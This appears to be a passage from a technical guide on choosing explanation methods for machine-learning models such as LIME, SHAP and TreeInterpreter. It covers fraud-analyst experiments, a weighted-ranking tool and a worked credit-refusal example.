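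Many studies ask volunteers to guess a model's output from an explanation, or to rate how much they trust it. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that neither measure predicts how well people do the real task. It also discusses an experiment in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen better with a model and its SHAP explanations than without either. None of them saw the model's score without the explanations, so the improvement may have come entirely from the score.

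### Three analysts and three explainers

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) separated the two effects in an experiment with three professional fraud analysts. An online retailer used a random forest to score payments for risk and sent the uncertain ones to the analysts. The analysts first judged 200 payments from the transaction details alone, then another 200 with the model's score added. Finally, they also saw an explanation, judging 300 payments each with LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, the tree-based method described earlier. Every explanation listed six features in the same format. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

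| Information shown | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

All three explainers improved accuracy over the score alone, by 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the data. Adding the model's score lowered their accuracy to about the level of guessing. Jesus and colleagues suggest this was because the model's scores for these payments were uncertain.

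The experiment cannot rank the explainers by accuracy. The researchers chose the sample size to detect differences of 15 points, and TreeSHAP led LIME by only 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 4. The stages always came in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain in speed.

The analysts' opinions of the three methods differed more clearly. They liked LIME least and rated it significantly lower than the other two for helping them decide faster. LIME's explanations were repetitive. One feature appeared in about 90% of them, and they used only 34 of the 111 features over the whole experiment, compared with 89 for TreeSHAP and 107 for TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter got the most positive answers, although the analysts were less accurate with it than with the other two.

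Repetition may also have made the analysts' decisions more alike. On payments that all three reviewed, pairs of analysts agreed 85% of the time with LIME and 64% with TreeSHAP. This is weak evidence in LIME's favour, because there were only about 40 such payments per explainer and analysts can agree on a wrong answer.

### Realistic fraud rates and costs

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included four of the original researchers, ran a second experiment with the same retailer, analysts and explainers. They changed several parts of the design:

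- Fraud made up 15% of the payments, as it did in practice.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague as well as accept or reject it.
- Each condition had 500 payments.
- Two new conditions showed explanations made of randomly chosen features, or of irrelevant ones such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp.
- The main measure was money lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

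The measure of money lost penalizes a missed fraud more than a wrongly blocked payment of the same size. With the researchers' settings, blocking a legitimate $100 payment costs only $80, because the customer may pay another way and will probably return. Missing a $100 fraud costs $300. An analyst who wrongly blocks three fewer $100 payments but misses one more $100 fraud makes two fewer mistakes but loses $60 more.

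| Information shown | Money lost | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
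| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

None of the explainers significantly changed accuracy or the money lost, compared with the score alone. Random and irrelevant explanations did about as well as real ones. LIME had the highest accuracy but also the largest loss, so whether it looks best or worst depends on the measure, though its differences from the score alone could be due to chance. Accuracy is an especially poor guide here because approving every payment would have been right about 85% of the time and caught no fraud.

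The analysts were significantly slower with TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. The reported times appear to include a ten-minute penalty for each payment passed to a senior colleague. If so, about 6 of TreeSHAP's 16 extra seconds came from passing on more payments and the other 10 from slower reviewing. TreeSHAP was also the first explainer the analysts used. In interviews, one analyst said they ignored explanations that made no sense, and another said they checked each one against the data. Both habits could change with experience.

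The two experiments differ most in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues say that the first experiment found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The two results are therefore compatible on whether explanations improve accuracy beyond the score alone. Explanations could still have a small benefit, because a test with 500 payments per condition can reliably detect only differences of about six points or more in accuracy.

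### What users say about explanations

Explanations made the analysts more confident but did not improve their decisions. In the second experiment, they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, which had been their least favourite in the first experiment. They recognised the random and irrelevant explanations as poor and rated the information lower, but their decisions were no worse.

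Teachers did not consistently prefer LIME or SHAP either. For *Trusting the Explainers*, researchers interviewed 26 university educators in science and engineering about models that predict which students will pass a course. The educators saw unlabelled explanations from both methods and chose the ones they trusted most, which were often decoys. More than 85% could still turn the explanations into ideas for changing a course. The interviews did not test whether those changes would help students, and a plausible but wrong explanation can also lead to ideas.

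Medicine has many more user studies. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) analysed 82 of them in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, and still think the practical value of explanations has not been tested enough in real settings. Their review is mainly about what such studies should measure rather than which explainer does best. They searched for papers in May 2024, so it does not cover later experiments.

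### Choosing for a new case

No explainer came out best in these experiments, so they do not support a default choice. Starting from the question someone needs answered is better, because it rules out most methods immediately.

| Question | Method to consider |
|---|---|
| Why is this prediction higher or lower than a typical one? | SHAP |
| How would this prediction respond to small changes in the input? | LIME with a narrow neighbourhood, or the gradient of a smooth model |
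| Which features does the model's accuracy depend on? | Permutation importance |
| How does the average prediction change with one feature? | Partial dependence or ALE |
| What would have to change to reverse this decision? | A counterfactual explanation |

The question should also specify which model output to explain. Sarpong and Commey put this first in a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, because software may explain a probability or a score on another scale. Many classifiers add up contributions on the log-odds scale, where the same contribution can have very different effects on the probability. A contribution of 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%.

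The next check is whether the features depend on one another. Pairwise correlations are quick to compute but can miss a feature that several others determine together. If total debt is the sum of ten independent debts of similar size, its correlation with each is only about 0.32, although the ten determine it exactly. Training a model to predict each feature from the rest would reveal this kind of dependence. For tables with correlated features, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting TreeSHAP with marginal filling by default, and discussing the conditional version when the dependence is built into the data, for example when one column is a function of another. For average effects, plotting the partial dependence and ALE curves together shows whether the choice between them matters.

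Explainers that use random sampling need several runs on the same input. Suppose income's score averages 0.20 and debt's averages 0.18, and each varies by about 0.03 between runs. A single run could easily rank debt first. Averaging four runs halves the noise, and so does using four times as many samples in one run if the method is already close to its long-run answer. Retraining the model separately tests how much the model's own use of the features varies. In their checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the random seeds, the number of samples and the remaining uncertainty.

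If more than one method still fits the question, a metric can help compare them, provided it passes Selbæk and Hammer's test of scoring intact explanations above damaged ones.

The explainers can also be tried on a model whose workings are known, such as a linear regression fitted to the same data. In *Compare-xAI*, Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2022) collected more than 22 tests of this general kind and ran more than 16 explainers through them, and no explainer passed every test. The tests check for a pattern instead of exact numbers, to avoid penalising a method for dividing credit in a different but reasonable way. For example, if a model treats cough and fever identically, the two should receive equal importance.

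Belaid and colleagues ran each test once with default settings, to imitate the way many data scientists use the software, so their results are weaker evidence about a carefully tuned explainer. They also average the test scores into an overall score, which can hide a failure on the one test that matters for a particular use. Someone with strongly correlated features should look at the correlation tests before the average.

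If the explanation is meant to improve decisions, the last step is a trial with the people who will use it. Based on the fraud experiments, the trial should compare the explanation with the model's score alone and with an explanation made of random features.

### Weighted scores

Matejová and Paralič (2025), in *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods*, offer a tool that combines many criteria into one ranking. It first filters a list of 113 explanation methods by properties such as data type. The user then supplies a table of scores for the remaining methods and a weight for each criterion. In the simplest of the tool's ten ranking formulas, a method's total is

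total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is a rescaled score and each w is its weight. The tool ranks the methods with all ten formulas and adds up points for their positions. With three methods, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none, so the maximum is 20.

Users can set the weights by rating each criterion from 1 to 10 or by comparing criteria in pairs. They can also use a formula called CRITIC to calculate the weights from the table. CRITIC gives more weight to a criterion if the methods' scores on it vary widely and do not follow their scores on other criteria. Matejová and Paralič demonstrate the tool on three cases.

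| Case | Weights | Points | Share of sensitivity tests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hateful images | Comparison of five criteria in pairs | LIME 20, SHAP 10, Grad-CAM 0 | LIME 98.5% |
| Predicting diabetes | CRITIC, 11 criteria | TreeSHAP 19, KernelSHAP 6, LIME 5 | TreeSHAP 94.3% |
| German Credit | CRITIC, 23 criteria | SHAP 29, LIME 20, SmoothGrad 9, integrated gradients 2 | LIME 81.5%, SHAP 15% |

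LIME barely beat SHAP in the first case. Seventy people aged 18 to 22 rated the explanations from 1 to 7, and the weights favoured trustworthiness (0.476) and understandability (0.234). With these weights, both methods average about 5.22, and LIME leads by less than 0.01. If two of the 70 people had rated LIME's trustworthiness one point lower, SHAP would have had the higher weighted average. The points exaggerate the gap because all ten formulas use the same ratings and weights, so their results are not independent.

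The diabetes case shows a weakness of calculated weights. CRITIC gave a weight of only 0.08 to fidelity, which is how well the explanation matches the model, and 0.23 to a criterion called representativeness. These weights come from how the three methods' scores varied, so they don't reflect what a doctor needs, and adding a fourth method could change them.

The sensitivity analysis tests whether the winner depends on the exact weights. It adds the same amount, between −0.40 and 0.40, to every weight and rescales them to sum to 1. In the credit case, the average weight is only about 0.04, so the largest shifts are about ten times that. Adding 0.40 leaves the weights nearly equal, ranging from 0.042 to 0.050. Subtracting 0.40 reverses their order after rescaling, so accuracy goes from the most important criterion to the least important.

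This explains why SHAP won with the original weights but LIME won most of the sensitivity tests. For the two smallest changes (0.021 in either direction), SHAP came first in 18 of 20 calculations. For the larger changes, LIME came first in 161 of 180. Matejová and Paralič conclude that LIME is the more robust choice, but their results support only the narrower claim that LIME does better when the original priorities are mostly flattened or reversed. A user who agrees with those priorities still has reason to choose SHAP.

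The analysis also never raises one weight on its own, so it doesn't cover users with a single main concern, such as speed. It doesn't vary the scores either, though they are the source of the uncertainty in the first case. Resampling the 70 respondents and repeating the ranking each time would show how often LIME and SHAP swap ranks.

A weighted total lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, so a fast, attractive explanation can rank first even if it misdescribes the model. Requiring a minimum faithfulness score before adding up the scores would prevent this.

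*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) uses weighted quality scores to merge several explanations into one instead of choosing the best. Merging can reduce noise when the methods estimate the same quantity. But LIME estimates slopes and SHAP estimates contributions, so a ranking that combines them may measure neither.

### A credit refusal and the effect of income

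A lender may need two methods for the same model and data. Suppose the model predicts the risk of default, in percentage points, as

risk = 40 − 0.4 × income + 8 × missed payments,

with income in thousands of dollars. The average applicant earns $50,000 and has missed 0.5 payments, so the average prediction is 24. The lender refuses anyone above 30. One applicant earns $45,000 and has missed three payments, which gives a risk of 46 and a refusal.

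The applicant wants to know why the risk was so high. SHAP with marginal filling gives 8 × (3 − 0.5) = 20 points to missed payments and −0.4 × (45 − 50) = 2 points to income. These add up to the 22-point gap between this applicant and the average, and missed payments are the main reason for it.

The lender's risk team wants to know how income affects predictions across all applicants. The partial dependence line falls by 0.4 points per $1,000 of income, or 24 points between $20,000 and $80,000. Income therefore has a large effect overall, even though it contributed little to this refusal. Sending the applicant this curve would draw attention to the wrong reason, while the risk team would conclude that income hardly matters if it relied on this applicant's SHAP value.

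The SHAP values also depend on the comparison group. If the lender compares the applicant with approved customers, who on average earn $60,000 and have missed 0.1 payments, the contribution of income rises from 2 points to 6 and the contribution of missed payments rises from 20 to 23.2. The lender should state in the refusal letter which group it used. The partial dependence line has the same slope for either group because this model has no interactions.

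The applicant can't learn directly from either method how to get approved. The risk has to fall by 16 points, which would take an extra $40,000 of income if the missed payments stayed on record. The applicant can't work this out from income's SHAP value of 2, because that value is measured from the average applicant, not from the lender's cut-off.
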